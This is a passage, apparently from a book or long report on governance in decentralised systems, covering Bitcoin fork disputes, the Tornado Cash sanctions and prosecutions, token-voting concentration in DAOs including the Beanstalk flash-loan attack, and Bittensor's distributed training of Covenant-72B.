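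James Hilliard, a developer and miner, found a way to satisfy both the companies and these users. His proposal, BIP 91 (Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 91), let 80% of miners commit to rejecting blocks without the SegWit signal. The miners adopted it in late July, a few days before the deadline, and SegWit took effect on 24 August.

Some supporters of big blocks left anyway and started Bitcoin Cash on 1 August, with eight-megabyte blocks and no SegWit. Bitcoin owners received one new coin for each bitcoin they held. Bitcoin Cash has since traded at a small fraction of bitcoin's price, and it split again in 2018 after another dispute about its rules.

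The second half of the New York Agreement failed. Most miners still signalled support for it in the autumn, but the Bitcoin Core developers refused to include it, many users campaigned against it and some of the companies withdrew. A node running Bitcoin Core would have rejected the larger blocks however much computing power had gone into them. Traders were already buying and selling claims on the future SegWit2x coin at prices far below bitcoin's. On 8 November, about a week before the planned date, six of the SegWit2x project's leaders called it off because they had not won enough support.

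The events of 2017 gave each group a chance to use its power, and exposed the limits of it:

| Group | What it blocked or forced | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | Held up SegWit by not signalling for it | Make users accept larger blocks |
| Companies | Got most miners to commit to SegWit | Carry out the hard fork they had agreed on |
| Bitcoin Core developers | Kept larger blocks out of the program most nodes ran | Switch SegWit on |
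| Users with nodes | Gave miners a deadline that they chose not to test | Produce blocks themselves |

Any of the first three groups could obstruct a change, but none could impose one alone. The users' role is less certain. They often get the credit for SegWit because the miners gave way just before the users' deadline, but the miners had already promised the companies that they would adopt it. The events of 2017 therefore don't show how much of the miners' decision was due to the deadline and how much to the agreement.

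### The dispute over non-payment data

A second user-activated soft fork, in 2026, provides a better test. Bitcoin transactions can carry data unrelated to payment, such as text and pictures, which every full node has to download. In October 2025 a new version of Bitcoin Core greatly relaxed its default limit on how much of one kind of this data nodes would pass on. The developers argued that people were already getting around the old limit in ways that burdened nodes more. Opponents thought that Bitcoin should be for money, and many switched to Bitcoin Knots, a rival program maintained by Luke Dashjr.

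Some of them then proposed BIP 110, a soft fork that would have capped such data for about a year. It needed the support of only 55% of miners. Without that support, nodes running the new rules would start in August 2026 to reject blocks that did not signal for the change. The same method had been used in 2017, but BIP 110 had much less support. Murch (2026), a Bitcoin developer, reported that just under 2.5% of blocks had signalled support in the last period before the deadline.

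When the deadline came on 8 August, the nodes enforcing BIP 110 cut themselves off from nearly all the miners. By Murch's count, their chain grew by two blocks while the main one grew by 134, which takes about 22 hours. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle to the available computing power only once every 2,016 blocks. At that rate, the small chain would have needed more than two and a half years to reach its first adjustment, and its only miner soon gave up.

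The next day Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, proposed marking the plan as closed. Tonoski (2026), in *BIP 110*, objected that the new rules were in force and that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing them. But the number of nodes is weak evidence of support, because one person can run many of them cheaply, whereas mining is expensive.

Dashjr has not accepted defeat. In November 2026 he argued in *Draft BIP* that the miners had broken Bitcoin's valid rules and were themselves attempting a "hostile hard fork". The document describes a hard fork that the minority had since made, which replaces the mining puzzle. Bitcoin's specialised mining chips can't solve the new puzzle, so the large miners can't use their existing machines to attack the small chain. David Bailey, who runs a company that holds bitcoin, had used almost the same insult for Dashjr's side. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Just Survived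 A 'Hostile Takeover' Attempt* reports his complaint that supporters of BIP 110 had spread AI-written arguments that took far more effort to rebut than to produce.

No rule could decide which chain was the real Bitcoin, because each side was applying the rules in its own software. Exchanges, miners and buyers decided by carrying on as before. Adam Back also opposed BIP 110, although Bitcoin Magazine notes that he objected less to its aim than to how its supporters tried to introduce it. BIP 110's failure suggests that users who ran nodes had influence in 2017 mainly because many companies and miners also wanted SegWit. Nodes can reject a block, but the miner loses no money unless the people who buy the miner's coins reject it too.

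The same obstacles stop changes that many people might like. Paul Sztorc spent ten years trying to get Bitcoin to adopt Drivechains, a system for attaching other blockchains to it. On 29 October 2026 he and his supporters launched a separate currency, eCash, that includes Drivechains. According to Business News This Week's press release *eCash Hard Fork Brings an App Ecosystem to Bitcoin*, ordinary bitcoin holders will receive one new coin for each bitcoin they own. In it, Sztorc says that Bitcoin's technical progress "has stalled".

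### Emergency power without a rule

Enough operators of Ethereum, Sui and Cronos agreed to take back stolen coins, although no rule gave anybody that power. They could do so because a ledger's history depends on which software its operators choose to run. Even Bitcoin's operators have changed its history this way. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, and within hours Nakamoto had published a corrected program and miners had abandoned the chain that contained them. Bitcoin then had few users and an active founder. A similar intervention now would need the agreement of far more people, and the block size dispute suggests that they would struggle to reach it unless the currency itself were in danger.

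The power still exists when no one has written it down, but it is harder to predict. Arbitrum's users can look up who may freeze their coins and how many council members must agree. Cronos users didn't know that two hours of transactions could vanish until it happened.

People who objected to the results in 2016 and 2017 could leave with a working copy of the currency, including existing balances. Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Cash have lasted for years, though at much lower prices than Ethereum and Bitcoin. *Cryptocurrency Forking as Voice and Exit* had predicted that the losing versions would disappear.

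Stablecoins weaken this right to leave. A group that forks Ethereum copies every USDT token on it, but the dollars that back those tokens stay with Tether, which will redeem the tokens on only one branch. Tether can therefore make one branch far more useful than the other, even if it takes no part in mining or voting.

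## Tornado Cash and the liability of software authors

Tornado Cash is an Ethereum program that hides where money came from. Ethereum's operators reversed The DAO theft after enough of them agreed to change the ledger, but they have made no such change to stop Tornado Cash. Its authors gave up the power to alter its central parts in 2020, and in 2022 the United States sanctioned it because North Korean hackers were using it. Courts then had to decide whether a government can sanction a program that nobody controls, and whether its authors are liable for what criminals do with it.

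### How the mixer works

Every payment on Ethereum is public. Someone who learns which address belongs to a particular person can see what that person has received and spent. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which breaks this trail by having many people pay equal amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to different addresses. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe the steps, which for a deposit of 1 ether are as follows:

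1. The user's computer picks a random secret, the note, and calculates a code from it called a commitment. Nobody can work back from the commitment to the note.
2. The user sends exactly 1 ether and the commitment to the pool, which adds the commitment to a public list.
3. Some time later, the user's computer produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user knows the note behind one of the commitments on the list, without revealing which one.
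4. The pool checks the proof and pays 1 ether to whatever address the user has chosen. It also records a number derived from the note, so that nobody can use the same note twice.

The amounts are fixed because otherwise an observer could match a deposit of 3.7 ether with a withdrawal of 3.7 ether. Privacy depends on the number of depositors. If 1,000 people each have 1 ether in the pool, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, but if there is only one depositor, the mixer hides nothing. Users can also give themselves away, for example by withdrawing to an address they have used before.

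A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and sending it some from an old address would restore the link between the two. Most users therefore need a relayer, an outside operator who submits the withdrawal, pays the fee and receives a small part of the withdrawal in return. On a withdrawal of 1 ether, the relayer might receive 0.02 and the user 0.98. The relayer never holds the user's money, because the pool pays the user's address directly.

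### What the founders gave up and what they kept

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov developed Tornado Cash with other contributors and put it on Ethereum in 2019. They could change the pools at first, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure involving more than 1,100 users, according to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the main American ruling on the sanctions. At least 20 of the project's smart contracts, including the pools, then became permanent, and only a change to Ethereum could now stop them.

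Other parts could still change. The project had a website that made the pools easy to use. Holders of TORN, the governance token of the project's DAO, could vote on new features but not on the pools. Even an attacker who gained full control of the voting in May 2023 couldn't have altered the pools.

The founders had also created a registry of relayers, and this registry could be changed. A relayer had to deposit TORN to join. On most relayed withdrawals, the registry charged the relayer a fee and passed it to holders who had locked up their TORN to vote. Those holders could therefore earn money from withdrawals they had no power to refuse. Using a relayer was optional, and nobody earned money from the pools themselves.

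### The sanctions and the fall in use

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put the website and 37 of the smart contracts on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with them. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019. Bitcoinist's *Tornado Cash Legal Fight* attributes $455 million of this to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. Americans could still read and copy the code, and those with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

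Use of the mixer fell immediately after the sanctions. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) counted transactions with the main ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. TORN lost about 60% of its value within days of the sanctions.

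People kept using Tornado Cash after the sanctions. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that 487 addresses deposited 47,057 ether, worth about $63 million, between 9 August and 1 October 2022. Some of these deposits were presumably legal, since the sanctions mainly bind Americans.

The government got this result without touching the pools. The main websites went offline, some exchanges blocked money that had come from the mixer, and popular digital wallets disabled access to it or displayed warnings. Someone with enough skill could still send commands straight to the pools, but most people rely on a website or a wallet, and either can cut off access. Each user who left also made the crowd smaller for the others to hide among, which probably led more people to leave. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use also collapsed on two other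 blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which had weaker ties to American companies.

The two studies differ on how much money stayed in the Ethereum pools. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that the balances fell at first but then recovered, and that all except the 100-ether pool held more on average after the sanctions than before. Brownworth and colleagues' Federal Reserve study seems more reliable on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which would come to over 500,000 deposits in that period, yet their own table lists only about 202,000 for the whole period to June 2025.

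Neither study shows how much money laundering the sanctions prevented. Criminals may have moved to other services, and the researchers had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. Judge Willett noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money, because nobody could lock them out of the pools.

### Exclusion of sanctioned transactions from Ethereum

The sanctions also put pressure on the people who add transactions to the ledger. Ethermine, then Ethereum's largest mining pool, had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other pool but stopped after the announcement. In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators. A validator chosen to propose a block now usually buys a finished one from a specialist called a builder, through an intermediary called a relay. Any of the three can keep a transaction out of a particular block.

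Estimates of how much exclusion took place depend heavily on which of these groups the researchers examined. The most common figure is the share of blocks that came from relays whose operators had promised to comply with the sanctions. The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reports that this share fell from 80% in November 2022 to 27% as validators moved to other relays. This figure doesn't show whether the blocks contained sanctioned transactions, and *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay advertised as compliant had let some through.

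Brownworth and colleagues looked at the blocks and at the 12 largest builders. From September 2022 the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions rose slowly, so there was no sign that builders as a group were excluding the mixer. On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled that the sanctions were lawful. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. The timing suggests many builders had been waiting to find out whether the sanctions applied to them.

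The mixer kept working because a few builders still included its transactions in their blocks. Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, accounted for nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still accepted. The study's estimates imply that the share of blocks with such transactions fell from about 1.1% to 0.4% when Titan and a smaller firm, Faith Builder, are excluded. With both firms included, it fell by only about 0.2 percentage points.

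One willing builder is enough to defeat a ban of this kind, though transactions take longer. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a transaction that only Titan would accept would wait about two minutes on average. If Titan had stopped accepting these transactions, users would have depended on much smaller builders.

Validators hardly changed their behaviour. The two largest together proposed about 40% of blocks and kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never accepted them. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reports that blocks containing these transactions paid 15–23% less in fees, so profit does not explain why the large validators accepted them. It concludes that some large operators believe in keeping the ledger open to everyone. Ethereum's designers had counted on financial incentives to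 keep the ledger open, but in this case it depended on the convictions of a few companies.

Ethereum's developers plan to reduce this dependence with a mechanism called FOCIL, in which other validators list transactions that the next block must include. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) estimates that under FOCIL an attacker could still use bribes to keep a transaction out for two minutes, at a median cost of €15.40. The design it proposes would raise the cost to €141. These estimates cover only bribery, whereas the builders of 2023 were responding to a court ruling. FOCIL should help against legal pressure as long as some validators are beyond its reach or willing to ignore it.

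### The Van Loon ruling

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions in court. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. The six users lost in August 2023 and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On 26 November 2024 Judge Willett and two colleagues ruled for the users.

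The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others from using it. He concluded that nobody owns the pools, because nobody can keep anyone from using them, and so the Treasury could not block them.

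The Treasury replied that its regulations define property broadly enough to include contracts and services. The lower court had agreed that the pools were contracts and compared them to a vending machine, which is a standing offer to anyone who puts money in. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He reasoned that a contract needs two parties, and there was nobody on the other side of a deposit. He also held that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools are a tool that people use.

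The ruling was narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. Willett's argument covered only the contracts that nobody could change. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the pools. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks and probably could not rely on his argument.

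In a lawyer's commentary, *Fifth Circuit Strikes OFAC’s Ability to Block Cryptocurrency Transactions*, Swanson (2025) attacks the ruling as a simple-minded reading of an old statute that frees a tool used by North Korea. Judge Willett accepted that the result had real drawbacks and said that Congress should update the law if it wanted a different result. That is a reasonable position for a judge, but it gives software authors an odd incentive to destroy their ability to shut out criminals, because keeping it leaves the Treasury something to sanction.

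The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in use by 19 June, when their data end. Three months of evidence is limited, but it suggests that lifting sanctions does not quickly bring back users who have left.

### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

Whether the Treasury can block a program is a separate question from whether its authors committed a crime. Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living in Amsterdam, in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, and he appealed. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes the judge, Henrieke Slaar, calling the mixer "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". On that view, the authors' inability to stop the criminals is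 no defence, because it resulted from the design they chose. The judge's description is hard to reconcile with users like Almeida, though building a tool can be reckless even if some of its users are honest.

The American authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 and charged him with conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, to launder money and to evade sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the first charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the other two, which carry far longer maximum sentences.

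Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all three counts, arguing that the evidence was too weak. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* summarises the arguments at the hearing on 9 April 2026. His lawyers said that he had maintained a lawful service for ordinary people and had not joined the launderers who also used it. They also said that convicting him would make it a crime to publish decentralised software and breach the First Amendment, the free-speech protection at issue in Bernstein's case.

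The defence also relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. The court held that Cox was not liable because it had neither encouraged the piracy nor designed its service for it. The prosecutors answered that Cox had a robust system for dealing with infringement, whereas Storm had adopted half-measures to distract the police and had himself described them as "easy to bypass". They argued that he had kept running and updating the service, and had collected millions of dollars in fees, knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it.

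Failla pressed the prosecutors on where the crime began. One of them said that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime in itself, but suggested that maintaining it could be. The distinction is awkward because only the parts outside the pools needed maintenance, and those parts did not hold the stolen money. But it has some logic, because by the time Storm was updating the website, he had much better evidence of who was using the mixer than when he wrote the code, and he could have stopped working on it.

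The Justice Department has not been consistent. After the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, one of its senior officials, said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime and that the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralised software that only automates payments between users. Prosecutors in New York still asked to retry Storm in October 2026 on the two undecided counts. Failla did not rule on Storm's request for acquittal at the April hearing, and the retrial is now due to begin on 26 April 2027.

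Prosecutors have an easier task when a mixer's operator handles the customers' coins. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Much of the appeal concerned whether the evidence reliably linked him to the service, and the judges did not have to decide whether anyone had been running it.

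### The control test in the CLARITY Act

Storm's conviction rests on the rules for money transmitters, businesses that move other people's money. These businesses must register, identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The CLARITY Act, a bill on the regulation of cryptocurrency markets, would make money transmitter status depend on control of users' funds. Developers who have neither the legal right nor the practical ability to move those funds on their own would not be money transmitters. The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 and has not become law.

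One advantage of the test is that a developer can apply it before releasing a program, whereas a test based on intent leaves the matter to a jury years later. Another is that it fits the purpose of the rules, since a bank can check a customer's identity before it sends a payment but the author of a permanent smart contract cannot.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, objected in January 2026 that the exemption would weaken the law against unlicensed money transmission. Tornado Cash shows why they might worry. Its founders could not move money out of the pools after 2020, so the exemption would have given them a strong defence to the money transmission count. The website, the registry and the fees, which prosecutors emphasised, would not count under the test. A developer could run a profitable service around a permanent program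 and have none of the duties of a business whose staff do the same job. Prosecutors could still charge the developer with money laundering or sanctions evasion, but they would have to prove a guilty state of mind, and Storm's jury could not agree on those counts.

A test of this kind may also discourage safeguards. Suppose two developers release similar programs, but only one keeps a key that can return stolen money to its owners. Because that developer can move users' funds, they may need a licence, while the other is exempt. The companies and councils that froze Binance's stolen coins in October 2026 could do so only because they had kept similar powers. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting narrow emergency powers, though it would have to define an emergency.

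### Whether giving up control ends responsibility

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights is in a similar position to Tornado Cash's founders in 2020. Neither can take back what they released or choose who uses it. If giving up control ended responsibility, developers of anything dangerous would have a reason to give up control as early and completely as possible. But if authors remained liable for every later use, few people would publish privacy tools or open models, and many honest users would be worse off.

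It is better to treat giving up control as a decision and to judge it by what the author knew at the time. That judgement should consider how likely serious misuse was, whether a safer design would have served honest users nearly as well, and whether the author could have tested the program or released it in stages while it was still possible to withdraw it. The Fifth Circuit did not rule this out, because it held that the Treasury could not block the pools but left open who might be to blame for creating them.

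An author's conduct after the release should be judged separately. Storm could not close the pools, but prosecutors said he kept updating the service and earning fees from it. A developer who publishes a model's weights and then sells a hosted version also keeps some control, and can refuse customers who misuse that version. A developer who only publishes the weights has no service to shut down, so the case for or against them depends almost entirely on the decision to publish.

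## Token voting and the Bittensor dispute

Holders of Tornado Cash's TORN tokens vote in proportion to the number they have locked up. Most DAOs vote in a similar way, sometimes on large sums. The DAO of Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum, had a $4 billion treasury in 2022, and its voters had already given $20 million to a new lobbying group. Token voting is meant to spread this power among many people, and researchers have used public voting records to check whether it does.

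### One token, one vote

A DAO can't easily give each person one vote, because anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like. It counts tokens instead, so someone with 1,000 tokens has 1,000 votes whether they keep them at one address or a hundred. In the most common design, holders must delegate their tokens to an address, which may be their own, and only delegates can vote. If a proposal passes, a smart contract usually carries it out.

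The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties needed for a majority. If five people hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 of a DAO's 100 tokens, the coefficient is 2, because the largest holder has only 40 tokens but the two largest have 70.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to almost 1 when one person in a large group holds everything:

G = Σ |x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>| / (n × T)

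The sum adds the difference in holdings for every pair of people, n is the number of people and T is the total number of tokens. The ten differences in this DAO add up to 180, so G = 180 / (5 × 100) = 0.36.

If 95 more people join with almost no tokens, the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.97, even though the same two people still control every vote. A very high Gini coefficient may therefore mean only that a DAO has many tiny accounts. The Nakamoto coefficient is a better guide to who can win a vote.

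Delegation can change the result in either direction. If the three smallest holders all delegate to the person with 30 tokens, that person has 60 votes and the Nakamoto coefficient falls to 1, although the delegate now represents four of the five members.

### Voting power in real DAOs

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) covers delegations and votes up to 1 March 2022 in three Ethereum DAOs: Uniswap, the lending service Compound and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which lets people use readable names in place of addresses. Compound had 188,198 token holders, but eight delegates held a majority of the votes. A majority was held by 11 delegates in Uniswap and 18 in ENS.

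A larger study, *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023), found that these three were among the less concentrated. It examined 21 DAOs as they stood on 31 January 2023, leaving out exchanges' accounts and smart contracts, whose tokens normally can't vote. Fewer than ten delegates held a majority in 17 of the DAOs, and three or fewer did in 12. A single delegate held a majority in Strike, but the DAO's Gini coefficient of 0.67 was among the lowest in the study because it had only four delegates.

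Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, followed five DAOs to June 2025. The Gini coefficients for voting power were all above 0.94. The three studies together give the following numbers of delegates needed for a majority:

| DAO | March 2022 | January 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Compound and Uniswap have spread voting power a little more widely since 2022. The ENS figure fell so sharply that the drop may come from a difference in method. Feichtinger and colleagues found that one contract held about 61% of all ENS tokens. Nobody could yet vote with those tokens, and the study excluded the contract.

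All these figures count addresses rather than people, so they can make a DAO look more decentralised than it is. Two of the Compound delegate addresses with the most supporters in 2025 belonged to the venture capital firm a16z, and two more belonged to another investor, Polychain.

### Why a few holders win votes

Voting power often starts to become concentrated when a project hands out its tokens. Uniswap, for example, divided its first tokens among its team, early investors and early users. The tokens are tradable, so anyone with enough money can then buy votes.

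Low turnout gives large holders more influence. In the Compound and Uniswap votes that Fritsch and colleagues studied, less than 10% of all tokens took part on average, or about 15% of those in circulation. Someone with 7.5% of the circulating tokens could therefore have won a typical vote. Turnout among shareholders of American companies is about 70%. Abstaining makes sense for small holders, who would have to read the proposal and pay a transaction fee to cast a vote that almost never changes the result.

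Some token holders cast votes that do not count. Feichtinger and colleagues found that on an average day almost 30% of ENS votes came from accounts with no voting power. They suspect that many of these voters did not know they first had to delegate their tokens to themselves.

Delegation should help people who are too busy to vote, but they have to find a delegate. Many use Tally, a website that can rank delegates by how many votes they already have, which helps the largest delegates gain more. Messias and Ide also compared delegates' records with what token holders wrote in DAO forums, and concluded that delegates and holders often had different priorities. They could match only 391 accounts to forum users, and people who post in governance forums are probably not typical holders.

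### The Beanstalk attack

When votes are for sale, a thief can buy a majority, and on Ethereum the thief may not need any money of their own. A flash loan lets anyone borrow a huge sum without collateral, provided they repay it within the same transaction. If they don't, the loan is undone.

Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar, gave votes to people who deposited certain tokens with it. An emergency rule let two-thirds of the votes pass and carry out a proposal one day after somebody had submitted it. In April 2022 an attacker used the rule as follows:

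1. On 16 April the attacker submitted a proposal that would send them the project's funds.
2. A day later the attacker took out flash loans of about $1 billion.
3. They exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes and deposited them, which gave them more than two-thirds of the total.
4. They passed their own proposal under the emergency rule, and Beanstalk's program sent them the funds.
5. They withdrew the deposit and repaid the loans.

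Steps 2 to 5 happened in a single transaction, so nobody could intervene between them. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million of it.

Compound and Uniswap stop flash-loan attacks by counting the tokens that each delegate had at an earlier moment, so tokens borrowed for one transaction carry no votes. They also make successful proposals wait before taking effect. These measures do not stop an attacker who buys tokens in advance or bribes delegates. When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, a small group of key holders had the power to change its program, instead of token voters.

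### Representation and the right to sell

Supporters of token voting can compare a few delegates holding most of the votes to a few hundred politicians in a parliament, but the strength of that defence depends on whom the delegates represent. Feichtinger and colleagues looked for "community delegates", who get less than half of their votes from any one holder. These delegates had about half of the votes in ENS and two other DAOs, Gitcoin and Hop. The people who voted in ENS represented about 60% of its token holders on average. In Compound and Uniswap, community delegates had about 10% of the votes or less. Most of the voting power there belonged to delegates who mainly represented one large holder and were often probably that holder.

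Large delegates also rarely overrule small ones. Fritsch and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed on only 6 of Compound's 84 proposals and one of Uniswap's. The Uniswap count may understate disagreement, because Uniswap holds two informal polls before each binding vote and the most contentious proposals may never reach a binding vote.

Another reply is that a DAO is like a company, whose shareholders can sell if they dislike how it is run. Selling protects holders against slow mismanagement, but the price falls as soon as other holders hear the bad news, so most people sell too late to avoid the loss. Selling also does nothing for people who use a service without owning its tokens.

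### Bittensor's subnets and the Triumvirate

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, and Ala Shaabana founded it in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that all TAO was worth a total of $2.7 billion by December 2025. The founders kept no tokens at the launch, so Bittensor avoided the unequal initial token holdings that many DAOs have.

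The work takes place in more than 128 subnets, each devoted to one task, such as training language models or answering users' requests. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains that a subnet's owner pays a registration fee and sets its rules. Participants called miners do the AI work, and validators grade it. Despite their names, neither group adds entries to Bittensor's ledger.

Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, which people buy with TAO. The more TAO they put into a subnet, the larger the share of newly issued TAO it tends to receive. The subnet's owner gets 18% of what it earns. TAO holders can influence which subnets receive new TAO, but they have no vote on the network's rules.

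Three key holders called the Triumvirate, all employees of the Opentensor Foundation, control those rules. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, any two of them can change the network's software or pause the network, and the foundation has not disclosed who they are. The Rao Foundation runs the computers that add entries to the ledger. Steeves led the Opentensor Foundation until February 2026 and is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation.

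In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* described a Senate of the delegates with the most stake, which had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by majority vote. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate from the software, and a newer guide, also called *Governance*, stated that there was "no on-chain voting today". The Nakamoto coefficient for changing Bittensor's rules is therefore 2, or 1 if the foundation can tell its employees how to use their keys. That is lower than in most of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied.

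### Training Covenant-72B over the internet

Bittensor's best-known product came from the company Covenant AI, which ran three subnets. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a language model with 72 billion weights on computers owned by many different people. Earlier projects of this kind had approved each participant in advance, but anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave this one at any time. The network paid participants, and Covenant AI expected each one to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

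Developers normally train large models in one building because the chips have to exchange their results after every step, and home or office internet connections are far too slow for that. Covenant AI made the exchanges rarer and much smaller:

1. Each participant starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on text assigned to them, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The participant's computer works out how much each weight has changed and adds most of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds.
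3. It divides these numbers into blocks of 4,096, keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block and rounds them heavily. It saves the rest for later rounds.
4. It uploads the result. Everyone downloads the updates chosen for that round, averages them and applies the average, so all the copies are identical again.

A block of 4,096 ordinary 32-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits. A participant sends 64 numbers from each block, and each needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The total is 896 bits, which makes the update about 146 times smaller. With 20 participants, each round of exchanges took 70 seconds, so the chips were training for about 94.5% of the time.

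Because strangers could join, Covenant AI also needed to catch people who sent junk or copied someone else's work. A program called Gauntlet applies a sample of the updates to the model and measures whether it predicts text better. An honest participant's update should help more with the text they were assigned than with other text, so Gauntlet compares the two and marks down anyone whose update doesn't. It accepts at most 20 updates a round and scales them so that no single one can dominate the average.

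Gauntlet rewards updates that improve the model's predictions, so it could miss an update that improves them while also teaching the model hidden bad behaviour. Jia Tan similarly earned trust by contributing useful patches to xz.

On average, 24.4 participants were active at a time and Gauntlet used 16.9 of their updates. At least 70 took part over the whole run. The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse on several other tests. This is a considerable technical achievement, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was far behind the leading models of 2026.

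The project distributed the computing work, but Covenant AI made the important decisions. It chose the model's design and training text, and changed the training settings partway through. All updates also passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI published the finished weights under a permissive licence.

### How far such training can grow

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, operations. That is near the top of the range that *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, found for the largest earlier runs over the internet. Epoch AI estimated that those runs had used about 1,000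 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also calculated that Covenant AI's network, which was still training the model at the time, was about 300 times less powerful than a leading data centre.

Training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted they would, because such projects have to find owners willing to contribute their chips. It looked at two large networks to gauge how much computing power owners might contribute. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's size in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners have about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for a data centre for a leading model.

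From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that networks like Covenant AI's could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but were unlikely to catch up this decade. The upper figure seems generous. Bitcoin shows how much investment a valuable token can attract, but its chips can't train AI models. AI networks would have to attract that much money while competing with large companies for suitable chips.

Epoch AI considers slow connections a smaller obstacle because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic. These methods waste some computing, and the waste grows with the number of sites. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run in one place.

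Even if this kind of training doesn't catch up, it could weaken AI regulation that depends on monitoring large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can find these sites easily and that only a few companies own them. Epoch AI concludes that models small enough to train over the internet may escape such rules. A company that splits a training run among its own data centres, which Epoch AI considers in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, poses much less of a problem because it still controls every site.

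### Covenant AI's departure

On 9 April 2026 Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare accused Steeves of running "decentralization theatre" and of punishing Covenant AI for disagreements. Steeves answered the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
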